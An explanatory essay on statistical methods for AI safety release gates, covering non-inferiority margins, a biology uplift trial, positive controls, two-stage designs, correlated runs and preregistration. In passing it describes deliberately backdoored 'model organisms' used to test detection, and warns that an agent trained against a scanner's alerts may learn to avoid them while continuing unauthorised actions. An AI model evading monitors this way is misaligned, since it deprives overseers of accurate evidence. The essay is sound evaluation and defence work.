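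The team must also decide whether the margin is a difference or a ratio, and analyse the data on the same scale, as EMA requires. Doubling the rate of harmful runs adds one per thousand if the starting rate is 0.1%, but a hundred per thousand if it is 10%. Ratios are common in medicine. For example, the limits for the heart risk of diabetes drugs are ratios of 1.8 and 1.3.

### The Active Site trial

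*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which the choice of test makes a large difference. Active Site, a research group, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or with the leading AI models of mid-2025. Participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions and no technical instruction. The main outcome was whether they completed three tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

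Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A one-sided test for a benefit of AI gave *P* = 0.759. A gate that failed the models only if they helped significantly would have passed them easily.

Suppose the gate had required evidence that AI does not double a novice's chance of success. Hong and colleagues set no such gate, and a doubling is only an illustrative margin. The observed ratio of success rates was 0.79, but its two-sided 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which does not rule out a doubling. The one-sided 95% upper bound, about 2.2, is also above 2. The models would not have passed, even though the group using them did slightly worse.

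After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five laboratory tasks, including pipetting and RNA measurement, because so few people had completed the core sequence. They estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so this analysis does not rule out a doubling either. The interval for the core sequence has the same upper end by coincidence.

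The trial was designed to detect a benefit, but it was too small to do even that reliably. The investigators had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A non-significant result was therefore more likely than a significant one, even if AI did double the odds. They conclude in the abstract that the models "did not substantially increase" completion, which seems stronger than the main result can support. Their statement that the pooled analysis probably excludes effects above 2.6-fold is more precise.

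The same data look more reassuring when the effect is measured as a difference. The upper bound on the increase in completion is about 5 percentage points. In an essay for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, one of the trial's authors gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that future trials might find. A gate with that margin would have passed the models. The ratio is much less certain because the baseline rests on only five people. It may still be the better scale for this threat, because the baseline outside the laboratory is probably lower than 6.6%. The laboratory supplied equipment and materials that a real novice would have to obtain.

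None of this would justify treating the trial as a gate in retrospect. The EMA rarely accepts a switch from a superiority test to a non-inferiority test after a trial has begun, partly because investigators will not have fixed a margin in advance. Participants also gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the trial's last weeks, so the system being tested changed. That is acceptable in a study of what novices could do with current AI, but a gate for releasing a particular model has to keep the version fixed.

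### Positive controls

A weak instrument is a bigger problem in a non-inferiority test than in an ordinary one. Poor measurement makes two things look more similar than they are, so investigators looking for a benefit will probably miss it, but investigators checking for similarity are likely to get a false pass. Regulators use the term *assay sensitivity* for a trial's ability to detect a difference that exists. EMA considers the ideal design a three-arm trial comparing the new drug, an established drug and a placebo. If the established drug does not beat the placebo, the trial could not have detected an ineffective drug.

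The planted log entries in the first stage test whether the scanner works, but not whether the gate's tasks would lead a harmful agent to misbehave. The gate therefore also needs a complete system with a known fault. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls such systems "model organisms", by analogy with laboratory mice. For example, researchers have built models with a hidden backdoor that makes them behave harmfully in response to a certain trigger, then checked whether safety methods detect the backdoor.

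In the running example, the team could alter a copy of the agent so that it takes an unauthorised action in about 5% of runs. It would mix 200 of that copy's runs with the others, in a sealed environment, without telling the reviewers which are which. About ten of the 200 runs should contain an unauthorised action. The team could decide in advance to record neither a pass nor a fail if reviewers find fewer than five of these runs. A perfect detection procedure would find fewer than five only 3% of the time, while one that caught 30% of them would do so about 82% of the time.

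The test should also rarely provoke harm in a well-behaved system. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that provokes harm in 90% of attempts on an unsafe model and 10% of attempts on a safe one. A clean attempt, meaning one that provokes no harm, is then nine times as likely with the safe model as with the unsafe one. If the procedure provokes harm in 85% of attempts on the safe model, a clean attempt is only 1.5 times as likely, and if it provokes harm equally often in both, a clean attempt gives no information about which model is being tested. Readers cannot tell these cases apart when a report states only how often an attack succeeded.

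Positive controls are limited because people tend to plant faults they already know how to look for. A gate that catches a crude backdoor may still miss a subtler behavior, so the planted fault should resemble the least obvious harm found in the first stage.

The Active Site trial had no positive control for its main outcome. A third group with a human instructor could have shown whether good help raises completion within eight weeks. If tutored novices had also rarely finished, the low completion rates would be weak evidence about AI's effect. The trial still had some sensitivity, because among participants who attended nearly all sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without it.

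### Inconclusive results

The Active Site data neither rule out a doubling nor establish one. If the gate has a third outcome for inconclusive results like these, the team doesn't have to either pass the system, which would bring back the wrong burden of proof, or declare it dangerous without evidence.

With 299 independent runs and a 1% margin, the rule could be as follows, using 95% one-sided bounds in both directions.

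| Events in 299 runs | What the data show | Verdict | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The rate is below 1% | Pass | Release |
| 1 to 6 | The rate could be on either side of 1% | Inconclusive | Withhold, then extend the test under a rule written beforehand, or redesign |
| 7 or more | The rate is above 1% | Fail | Withhold and repair the agent |

Many results will fall in the middle row, as inconclusive. An agent with a true rate of 0.5%, half the margin, has a 22% chance of passing, a 78% chance of an inconclusive result, and about a 0.1% chance of failing outright. If the team counted inconclusive results as failures, it would usually send a good agent like this one back for repairs it does not need. An agent with a true rate of 5% would fail outright about 99% of the time.

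An inconclusive result must never become a pass because a deadline has arrived. The consequence of an inconclusive result may reasonably be milder if the team can undo the release. The METR essay suggests that a few months at somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if the developer can still tighten the model's safeguards and misuse is unlikely. That reasoning doesn't apply when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, because no one can take them back. The essay also recommends that companies consider in advance which results would trigger safeguards, and build those safeguards early because they take months to develop.

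Some statisticians would object to any verdict that follows mechanically from the data. *A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences* says that nobody should use statistics to make automatic decisions about food safety, and EMA says that meeting the margin is not enough for a favourable judgement on a drug. The team can accept this objection when the agent passes, because a reviewer may still find a reason to withhold it. Discretion after a fail is more dangerous, because it would let someone who wants the release overrule the result.

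### Several criteria at once

Most teams worry about more than one harm. Suppose a gate has separate criteria for unauthorised deletions, leaked passwords and disabled logging. An agent just above a criterion's margin has a 5% chance of passing that criterion, an acceptable agent has a 90% chance, and the three results are independent. An agent's chance of passing the whole gate depends heavily on how the team combines the criteria.

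| The agent's true behaviour | Must pass all three | Must pass any one |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable on all three | 73% | 99.9% |
| Just above the margin on one | 4% | 99% |
| Just above the margin on all three | 0.01% | 14% |

Under a "pass all" rule, an agent with even one unacceptable rate has at most a 5% chance of passing the gate, however many criteria there are, because it must still pass the criterion for that harm. The team therefore does not need to make each criterion stricter as it adds more. But false fails (any result short of a pass for an acceptable agent) become more common as criteria are added, and would affect 27% of acceptable agents here. To bring an acceptable agent's overall chance of passing back to 90%, the team would have to run enough tests to give it a 96.5% chance on each criterion. It also helps to keep the list short by including only harms that would justify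 withholding the agent on their own.

A "pass any" rule nearly eliminates false fails, but it lets through an agent that leaks passwords as long as it doesn't delete files. An average score across the three harms has a similar flaw. "Pass any" makes sense only when the criteria are alternative ways to show the same thing, and then each criterion needs a stricter confidence level. With three criteria, the team could divide the 5% error rate by three and use a confidence bound of about 98.3% for each.

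The same arithmetic applies to a search for benefits or harms in a published study. Hong and colleagues tested four laboratory tasks separately and did not adjust for this, reasoning that each task involves a distinct skill. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be up to 19%. That is acceptable when the results are only descriptive, but a team that used them to reach a verdict would need to correct for the number of tests, as EMA expects for any objective that supports a conclusion about efficacy or safety.

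### Proxies for the harm

The team often can't measure the harm itself because producing it would be too slow, expensive or dangerous. It then needs a *proxy*, something easier to measure that stands in for the harm. Kaur takes the condition for using a proxy from medicine, where a substitute outcome supports a claim about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the relevant population.

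Biology benchmarks, which are sets of test questions, show how far the two can diverge. According to the METR essay, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet novices with access to o3 and similar models did not complete the core sequence more often. Measures closer to laboratory work can also be poor guides to the final result. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, but no more people in that group finished all three tasks.

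The benchmarks were useful while scores were low. A model that cannot answer the questions probably can't guide a novice through the work, so developers could treat a low score as evidence of low risk. A high score is harder to interpret, because the model's knowledge may not be enough to help a novice do the work. A low score on this kind of proxy can therefore support a pass, but once scores are high, the team needs a more direct test to decide between pass and fail.

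The essay proposes running trials like Active Site's about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers apply to every model in between. It puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks, and names skilled staff as the main constraint. A trial is a better proxy for the real danger than a benchmark, but the essay warns that it may still underestimate that danger, because many participants may be slow to learn how to use the models well. For example, about 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the essay adds that it will probably take more data to know whether images help.

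The team can check a quick measure for its own agent by applying it alongside the slow one. Suppose an automatic scanner flags suspicious runs and the team wants to stop reading every log. It collects runs from several agents, good and bad, and reviewers read them all and find 20 that contain an unauthorised action. The scanner flagged 19 of those, so it missed 5%, but with so few cases the true miss rate could be as high as 22%. To be safe, the team should lower the limit on the rate of detected actions from 1% to 0.78%. False alarms matter less, because a reviewer can read the flagged logs and clear them.

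That check holds only for agents like those in the sample. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* about easily scored measures that AI can improve without any change in the ability people care about. If developers train the next version against the scanner's alerts, the agent may learn to avoid the alerts while continuing the behaviour. After such training, the team should repeat the comparison with full human review before relying on the scanner again.

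## Sample sizes, error rates and the use of first-stage data

To turn a claim such as "fewer than 1% of runs" into a gate, the team has to decide how many runs to make, how many events to tolerate in them, and what to do with the 200 runs it already has.

### How many runs the gate needs

Suppose each run has the same probability *p* of containing an unauthorised action, and the runs are independent. The probability that *n* runs contain at most *c* events is the sum, for *k* from 0 to *c*, of

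C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*. The team sets *p* to the margin, 0.01, and looks for the smallest *n* that brings the sum down to 5% or less. An agent exactly at the margin then passes at most one time in twenty, and a worse agent passes less often.

If the gate allows no event, only the first term remains. The condition is 0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, and the gate needs 299 runs. If it allows one event, the condition becomes

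0.99^*n* + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99^(*n* − 1) ≤ 0.05.

The left side is 5.02% for 472 runs and 4.98% for 473, so the gate needs 473.

| Events allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |

All four designs give about the same protection against passing an agent at the margin, so the extra runs only reduce false fails. Going from 299 to 473 runs is worthwhile if the agent's true rate is 0.1%, but it helps much less if the rate is 0.5%. To pass an agent with a 0.5% rate at least 80% of the time, the team would need about 1,940 runs, with up to 12 events allowed. The team can't tell from a clean first stage which of these rates applies, because the chance that 200 runs are all clean is 82% at a rate of 0.1% and still 37% at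 0.5%.

Smaller margins require proportionally more clean runs, and a margin of 0.1% requires 2,995. Comparing two systems also requires a large sample. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

The 5% false-pass rate is a convention, and Kaur shows how to derive a stricter standard from how bad each error would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that before the test the model is equally likely to have a harm rate of 1% or 0.5%. A clean result must then shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of 100, which takes 915 clean prompts. With 299 clean prompts, the odds shift by a factor of only 4.5. A team that considers a false pass this harmful should therefore require more than 95% confidence.

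### Two readings of the same runs

Suppose the team chooses the gate of 473 runs with one event allowed, but does not decide whether the 200 first-stage runs count. It later finds that the result is a pass or a fail depending on whether they are included.

| First stage | Gate | Gate runs alone | All 673 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 events in 200 | 2 events in 473 | Upper bound 1.3%: no pass | 2 events, upper bound 0.93%: pass |
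| 3 events in 200 | 0 events in 473 | Upper bound 0.63%: pass | 3 events, upper bound 1.15%: no pass |

Either reading would be acceptable if the team had committed to it beforehand. For an agent with a true rate of 1%, the gate alone gives a false pass 5.0% of the time, and the pooled data 3.6% of the time. A team that picks the more favorable reading after seeing the results can also pass with no events in the first stage and exactly two in the gate. The chance of that is 0.134 × 0.098, or 1.3%, which raises the false-pass rate to about 6.3%.

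A team that looks at its 200 first-stage runs and then fixes the more lenient rule before the gate has the same false-pass rate, 6.3%, as a team that chooses after the gate. This is because the first stage alone determines which rule is more lenient. Pooling makes the test easier to pass if the first stage had no events, makes no difference if it had one, and makes the test harder to pass if it had two or more.

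A team that committed to using only fresh data for the second-stage test should still investigate if the first stage had three events in 200 runs and the second had none in 473. If the event rate had stayed constant, all three events would fall in the first 200 of the 673 runs only about 2.6% of the time. The agent may have improved, but the tasks may also have become easier or the scanner may have stopped working.

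### Repeated attempts

Repeated attempts raise the false-pass rate much more. If an agent at the margin has a 5% chance of passing the gate and the team tries five times with fresh runs, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%.

If the team measures ten independent criteria in one attempt, each with a 5% chance of a false pass, and bases its verdict on whichever looks best, the overall chance of a false pass is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. That chance is lower if the criteria tend to rise and fall together.

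Retrying also takes few runs. In a gate that allows no event, the team can stop an attempt at the first event, so an agent with a true rate of 1% uses about 95 runs per attempt on average. Five failed attempts would take about as many runs as one full gate, which has 473.

A team that expects to need several attempts can divide the error rate among them. With five attempts at 1% each, the overall false-pass rate stays just below 5%, but every attempt then requires 459 clean runs instead of 299. A team that repairs the agent between attempts can reasonably treat each gate as a new test if the repair works. If the repair does nothing, the next attempt only gives the agent another chance to pass by luck, and the team usually cannot tell beforehand whether a repair has worked. The team should at least report how many attempts it made.

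### Fresh data only

The simplest legitimate rule is to base the verdict on gate runs alone, so that the false-pass rate depends only on the gate. The team can then change the tasks, the scanner, the definition of an event or the agent after the first stage, as long as it freezes the new version before the gate.

The drawback is that the 200 first-stage runs do not count toward the pass-fail test. Other rules save some runs, but they restrict what the team may change or make the result harder to interpret.

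### Double sampling in factories

*Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) describes a factory inspection procedure that counts defects from both stages, for products used in the Bell telephone system. An inspector draws a sample from a lot and accepts the lot if the number of defects is at or below a low limit. If the number exceeds a higher limit, the inspector checks every remaining item. If the number falls between the limits, the inspector draws a second sample and accepts the lot if the combined number of defects in both samples is at or below the higher limit.

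The false-pass rate is the chance of passing at the first stage plus the chance of passing at the second. Dodge and Romig give an example with limits of 1 and 7 defects and a lot of 1,000 items, 5% of them defective. The first sample leads to acceptance 5.8% of the time and the second adds 4.2%. The total is 10%, which is the risk they based their tables on.

*Double Sampling Plan* (1991), a table from the US Department of Defense, has a particularly simple version for lots of 51 to 90 items. The inspector tests 21 items, accepts the lot if none is defective and rejects it if two or more are. If exactly one is defective, the inspector tests 21 more and accepts the lot only if all of those are good. A lot of 90 with nine defective items has an 8.0% chance of being accepted on the first sample and a 1.1% chance of being accepted on the second. The total of 9.1% is within the plan's 10% limit.

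A team that decides to extend a gate only after seeing an event will exceed its limit on false passes. For example, a team might plan a gate of 299 runs with no event allowed, see one event, and extend the gate to 473 runs because that design permits one. Each design has a false-pass rate of 5%, but the combination passes an agent at the margin 7.6% of the time. A gate planned with two stages could instead start with 330 runs. The agent passes if there are no events, and after exactly one event it needs 217 more runs without an event to pass. The false-pass rate is then 5.0%, with 3.6% from the first stage and 1.4% from the second. An agent with a true event rate of 0.1% passes 91% of the time and uses 382 runs on average, about a fifth fewer than the 473 runs in a single-stage gate with nearly the same chance of passing.

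Dodge and Romig report similar savings in inspection, generally more than 10% and up to 50%. They also say that single sampling is frequently the better choice because of the cost of interrupting work and handling a second sample. People still tended to prefer double sampling because they liked having a second chance, especially after a narrow failure. The same preference probably explains many improvised extensions.

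If a sample contained too many defects, a factory inspector could check the whole lot and replace the defective items. A team cannot inspect all of an agent's future runs, so it has to withhold an agent that fails the gate.

### Gehan's and Simon's designs

Cancer researchers use two-stage rules to decide whether a drug shrinks enough tumours to deserve a larger trial. E. A. Gehan proposed an early one in 1961. *Re-formulating Gehan’s design as a flexible two-stage single-arm trial* (Grayling and Mander, 2019) sets it out formally. Investigators choose a response rate that would make the drug worth pursuing, then treat just enough patients that a drug with that rate would be very likely to produce at least one response. For a response rate of 20% and a 5% risk of seeing none, they need 14 patients, because the chance that none of the 14 responds is 0.8^14, or 4.4%. The same calculation gives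 299 runs for a 1% margin.

If nobody responds in the first stage, the trial stops. Otherwise, investigators choose the size of the second stage to estimate the response rate with a certain precision. In *Phase II clinical trial of capecitabine and gemcitabine chemotherapy*, a study of advanced kidney cancer, the investigators would add 1, 4, 6 or 9 patients after one, two, three or four responses among the first 14 patients, respectively, and 11 after five or more.

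Gehan's design is good at discarding a drug that does nothing, but it has no rule for the final decision and doesn't control false positives. Simon notes in *Optimal Two-Stage Designs for Phase II Clinical Trials* that a poor drug with a 5% response rate still has a 51% chance of producing at least one response in 14 patients. Grayling and Mander nevertheless found 52 papers published since 2008 in which investigators used Gehan's design or a modified version.

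In 1989 Simon looked for the rule that exposes the fewest patients, on average, to a drug that does not work, while limiting both kinds of error. Suppose a response rate of 10% is uninteresting and 30% is worth pursuing. The investigators accept a 5% chance of pursuing a drug with a 10% response rate and a 20% chance of rejecting one with a 30% rate. The best rule is to treat 10 patients and stop if at most one responds. Otherwise they treat 19 more, and reject the drug if at most five of the 29 respond.

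For a drug with a true rate of 10%, the chance of a wrong acceptance comes from the following paths.

| Responses in the first 10 patients | Probability | Responses needed in the next 19 | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 73.6% | The trial stops | – | 0 |
| 2 | 19.4% | 4 or more | 11.5% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 3 or more | 29.5% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 2 or more | 58.0% | 0.6% |
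| 5 | 0.15% | 1 or more | 86.5% | 0.13% |
| 6 or more | 0.01% | None | 100% | 0.01% |

The contributions add up to 4.7%. If the drug is poor, the trial usually stops early, so it treats an average of 10 + 0.264 × 19 ≈ 15 patients. A single-stage trial with the same error limits needs 25 patients. If the drug has a true rate of 30%, the rule accepts it 80.5% of the time. Most of the wrong rejections are unavoidable in a trial this small, but 15% of such drugs are rejected at the first stage.

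The saving has drawbacks. The trial may need 29 patients instead of 25. Simon also warns that the first few patients may be unrepresentative if patients vary widely, and offers an alternative that starts with 15 patients and never exceeds 25. In *Making Inference from a Simon's Two-stage Design in Phase II Clinical Trials*, Koyama notes that investigators lack easy tools for calculating quantities such as a *p*-value once the data are collected. The usual formulas assume that the sample size did not depend on the results.

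The error rate also depends on whether investigators follow the stopping rule. If they always continue to 29 patients, because one response in ten patients still looks encouraging, the chance of accepting a drug with a 10% response rate rises from 4.7% to 6.4%.

Simon suggests the same designs for pilot studies of toxicity, with success defined as a patient who has no toxic event. A team testing an agent could likewise count runs without an unauthorised action as successes. It would have to calculate its own limits, because the published tables stop at distinguishing a success rate of 80% from one of 95%. It should also choose a stricter error rate than many drug investigators do, because an agent that wrongly passes a release gate reaches customers, while a poor drug that passes one of these trials still faces another.

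Before a team uses a written rule for extending a study as a gate, it needs to calculate how often the rule gives a false pass. Hua (2026), in *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, preregistered a study of whether a language model avoids learning how its choices affect others. The plan calls for 40 runs in each condition, and 40 more if any planned comparison shows a difference of at least 10 percentage points or the pattern is unclear. If two conditions both had a true rate of 50%, their observed rates would still differ by at least 10 points about 43% of the time after the first 40 runs in each. That is acceptable for Hua, who plans a descriptive summary with confidence intervals rather than a pass-fail decision.

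### Letting the first stage set the standard

Grayling and Mander use a more flexible method to add a proper test to Gehan's design. Before the first stage, investigators set a second-stage error rate for each possible first-stage result. They can allow a higher error rate after a good result than after a bad one, provided that the average, weighted by how likely each result is for a system at the limit, stays within 5%.

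The agent team could assign 20% after a clean first stage, 7% after one event, 1% after two, and no chance of passing after three or more. For an agent at the margin, those first three results have probabilities of 13.4%, 27.1% and 27.2%, so the overall false-pass rate is

0.134 × 0.20 + 0.271 × 0.07 + 0.272 × 0.01 ≈ 4.8%.

The gate would require 161 clean runs after a clean first stage, 265 after one event and 459 after two. An agent with a true event rate of 0.1% would pass 83% of the time and use 383 runs on average, including the first stage. If the gate counted only fresh data and allowed no events, the same agent would use 499 runs and pass 74% of the time.

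To get this saving, the team must write all this down before its first run and keep the agent, tasks and scoring the same throughout. But if the first stage is meant to find faults in the scoring, the team will usually change the scoring afterwards.

### Combination tests

In 1994 Peter Bauer and Karl Köhne published a method that lets investigators redesign a trial between stages without planning every change in advance. The investigators calculate a *p*-value from each stage separately and combine the two by a rule fixed at the start. In the agent example, the *p*-value is the chance that an agent exactly at the margin would do at least as well as this one did, which is 0.134 for 200 clean runs.

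Bauer and Köhne's procedure uses Ronald Fisher's product test, as *Adaptive designs based on the truncated product method* explains. The investigators multiply the *p*-values from the two stages and reject the null hypothesis if the product is at most a threshold *c*. When the null hypothesis is true and the *p*-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that the product is at most *c* is *c* + *c* × ln(1/*c*). Setting this probability to 5% gives *c* ≈ 0.0087.

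*C-REGS 2*, the plan for an observational trial, adds rules for stopping early. The trial ends in success if the first *p*-value is at most 0.0299 and in failure if it is at least 0.3. Otherwise it continues, and succeeds if the product is at most 0.0087. The total false-positive rate is

0.0299 + 0.0087 × ln(0.3 / 0.0299) ≈ 0.05.

Investigators can instead convert the two *p*-values to normal scores and add them, with equal or unequal weights. *Simultaneous confidence intervals that are compatible with closed testing in adaptive designs* gives the equal-weight version and notes that, after an interim look, investigators may change the sample size or the share of patients in each group, or drop some hypotheses.

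The method works because the redesign cannot make the second *p*-value misleading. *Adaptive seamless clinical trials using early outcomes for treatment or subgroup selection* states that, if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the second *p*-value is at most 0.05 must be no more than 5% whatever the first stage showed, and likewise for every other level. Separate, independent runs satisfy this condition unless the team selects among them after seeing their results.

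The flexibility requires more runs. The table assumes that the first stage has no events in 200 runs and shows how many more event-free runs the team would need to pass under each rule.

| Rule | Further clean runs needed | What the team may change after the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all runs, as planned before the first stage | 99 | Nothing |
| Set the gate's error rate by the first-stage result, as above | 161 | Only the number of runs, by the written rule |
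| Add normal scores with equal weights | 219 | The number of runs and the mix of tasks, without a prior plan |
| Multiply *p*-values | 273 | The same |
| Use fresh data only | 299 | Anything, before the freeze |

Multiplying *p*-values causes a large loss of power for clean results at a 1% margin, although the *C-REGS 2* plan describes the loss as negligible compared with a study of fixed size. The team needs 473 clean runs in total instead of 299, so its 200 first-stage runs reduce the number needed at the gate by only 26. Adding normal scores needs fewer runs in this case.

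A more serious problem is how to interpret a combined result after a change. *RNA Polymerase Inhibitor Enisamium for Treatment of Moderate COVID-19 Patients*, which reports a trial that used the method, explains that the combined test is of an intersection of null hypotheses. If the test rejects this intersection, at least one of the hypotheses is false, but investigators do not know which. In that trial, the interim analysis covered 375 patients in two groups and found nothing promising for the whole population, so the investigators examined the groups separately. To claim a benefit for one group in this situation, investigators also need to test every combination of hypotheses that includes the one for that group.

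If the agent team repairs the agent after the first stage and then combines the *p*-values, a significant result shows only that at least one of the two versions has a rate of unauthorised actions below 1%. A new version that is worse than the old one could therefore pass the gate because of the old version's good results. Changing the definition of an unauthorised action between stages causes the same problem. Combination tests are suitable for changing the number of runs, but a new agent or a new definition calls for fresh data.

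A safety team should also combine one-sided *p*-values, because a two-sided *p*-value can be small when the agent did surprisingly badly. *C-REGS 2* did not combine one-sided *p*-values.

### The first stage as a screen

When reviewers read only the logs that the scanner flags, they never see a harmful run that it misses, so the two detection rates multiply. If the scanner catches 90% of harmful runs and reviewers recognise 90% of those it passes on, the procedure detects

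0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81,

or 81%. At this detection rate, an agent with a true rate of 1% produces detected events in only 0.81% of runs, so a gate with no event allowed needs 369 clean runs instead of 299.

The reviewers' detection rate of 0.9 must refer to the harmful runs that reach them. If the team measured it on all harmful runs, the combined rate could be between 80% and 90%, depending on whether the scanner and reviewers miss the same cases. It is safer to plant harmful logs at the start of the procedure and count how many the reviewers flag at the end.

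If reviewers read every log and the team counts a run as harmful when either test flags it, the detection rate rises to 99%, assuming the misses are independent. The drawbacks are the extra reading and the false alarms from both tests.

Screening whole agents carries a similar risk. Suppose a developer sends an agent to the gate only if its first stage contains an event, and releases the others. Because the first stage then acts as a gate with a much weaker criterion, an agent with a true rate of 1% skips the real gate 13% of the time. It also sometimes passes the real gate of 299 runs, so the developer releases it about 18% of the time overall. If the developer instead tests only agents with a clean first stage, it releases the same agent 0.7% of the time, but an agent with a true rate of 0.1% gets through both stages only 61% of the time.

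### Repeated runs of the same tasks

All these sample sizes assume independent runs, but few teams have 473 different tasks. Suppose the team has 43 tasks and runs the agent 11 times on each. An agent that oversteps once on a task is likely to do so again on that task, so the repeats add less information than new tasks would. The *intra-task correlation* measures how similar the results are within a task, where 0 means that runs on the same task are no more alike than runs on different tasks, and 1 means that they always agree.

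With a correlation of 0.2, the usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (11 − 1) × 0.2 = 3. The 473 runs then carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, so even a clean result can only put the upper bound on the rate at about 1.9%. If the team ignored the correlation, it would report an upper bound of 0.63%.

Because this correction is only a rough guide, Kaur recommends a *beta-binomial* model, in which each task has its own event rate. For 43 tasks with 11 clean runs each and a correlation of 0.2, the model gives an upper bound of about 1.2%. This differs from the corrected bound because the correction is based on how much clustering increases the variance in the number of events, and clustering increases the chance of seeing no events by less. The agent does not pass a 1% margin with either bound.

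A gate with no events provides no information about the correlation, because there is nothing to compare. The team must estimate the correlation from the first stage or from runs of a deliberately faulty agent, and neither estimate will be precise. According to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), simulations of clinical trials have shown that pilots are usually too small to estimate such a correlation well enough to plan the main study.

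Measurements on language models suggest that a correlation of 0.2 may be too low. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports correlations from 0.59 to 0.95 for repeated runs on a code benchmark. At 0.59, the usual correction reduces the 473 runs to the equivalent of about 69 independent runs and raises the bound to 4.3%. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models graded the same answer ten times, and the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Neither study measured rare harmful actions, for which the correlation may differ, but a team that assumes a lower value should have evidence for it.

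The setting that controls a model's randomness also affects how much repeated runs add to the sample. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, puts 225 short scenarios to each model 30 times, with randomness set to zero. The answers hardly varied between repeats, so treating all 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

More repeats cannot solve the problem, so the gate needs new tasks, even though these are harder to write than repeats are to run. As the number of runs per task grows, the information from each task approaches that of 1/ρ independent runs, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With ρ at 0.2, the limit is five per task, so 43 tasks could never be worth more than 215 independent runs, well short of the 299 needed. By the usual correction for correlation, the team would need either 82 tasks with 11 runs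 each, 902 runs in all, or 299 tasks with one run each.

When every run is clean, an ordinary statistics package gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for similar scores within groups of questions, but these are also zero for clean data because the formula uses the differences between the scores and their average. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that intervals based on such standard errors also fail in small clustered tests with mixed results. Of the methods it compared, only a Bayesian model that represents the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

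Before any of these calculations, the team must define what counts as one run. Kaur cites the published documentation for Claude 2, an AI model from Anthropic, which reports harmful results for 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but the documentation does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is what users would experience. Kaur also points out that a human tester who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, has completed one trial. An independent repeat must start again with a different tester or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

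## Fixing the criteria before the data

Suppose two teams each test the same agent on 473 tasks, and each finds one unauthorised action. Both report a pass under the same rule, which allows at most one such action in 473 runs. The first team wrote the rule before its runs, and the second wrote it afterwards. Since the results and the rule are the same, it isn't obvious why anyone should trust the first team's verdict more.

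### Does the date of a criterion matter?

Some statisticians think that researchers' plans don't affect what data can tell us about an unknown rate. According to the *likelihood principle*, all of that information lies in the likelihood, which is the probability of the data for each possible value of the rate. Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963), in *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research*, concluded from this principle that researchers may stop collecting data whenever they like.

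Suppose a gate ends with two events in 473 runs, the second in the last run. If the team had planned 473 runs, an agent with a true rate of 1% would have two or fewer events 14.8% of the time. If the team had planned to continue until the second event, the same agent would take at least 473 runs to reach it only 5.0% of the time. A conventional test therefore gives different results for the same logs, depending on the plan. The likelihood is proportional to *p*^2 × (1 − *p*)^471 under both plans. A Bayesian who initially treats all rates as equally probable would, under either plan, put the probability that the rate is below 1% at 85%.

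Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) raise a different objection in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, arguing that a test is only as informative as the link between the theory and the statistical prediction. In their view, registering a prediction does not strengthen a weak link, and it is unnecessary when the link is strong because anyone can derive the prediction at any time.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that a claim has passed a *severe test* only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. This depends on what the researchers would have done with other results. Suppose that if the second team had found four events, it would have narrowed its definition until only one counted. The team would then have passed almost any agent, so its pass is weak evidence even though it never had to narrow the definition.

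Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that fitting a theory to known data is a fault only if the method does not guard against overfitting. A researcher overfits by adjusting a model so closely to the data that it follows the noise, which nobody can do with data that don't exist yet. If a judge can inspect the method directly, knowing whether the theory came before the data adds nothing.

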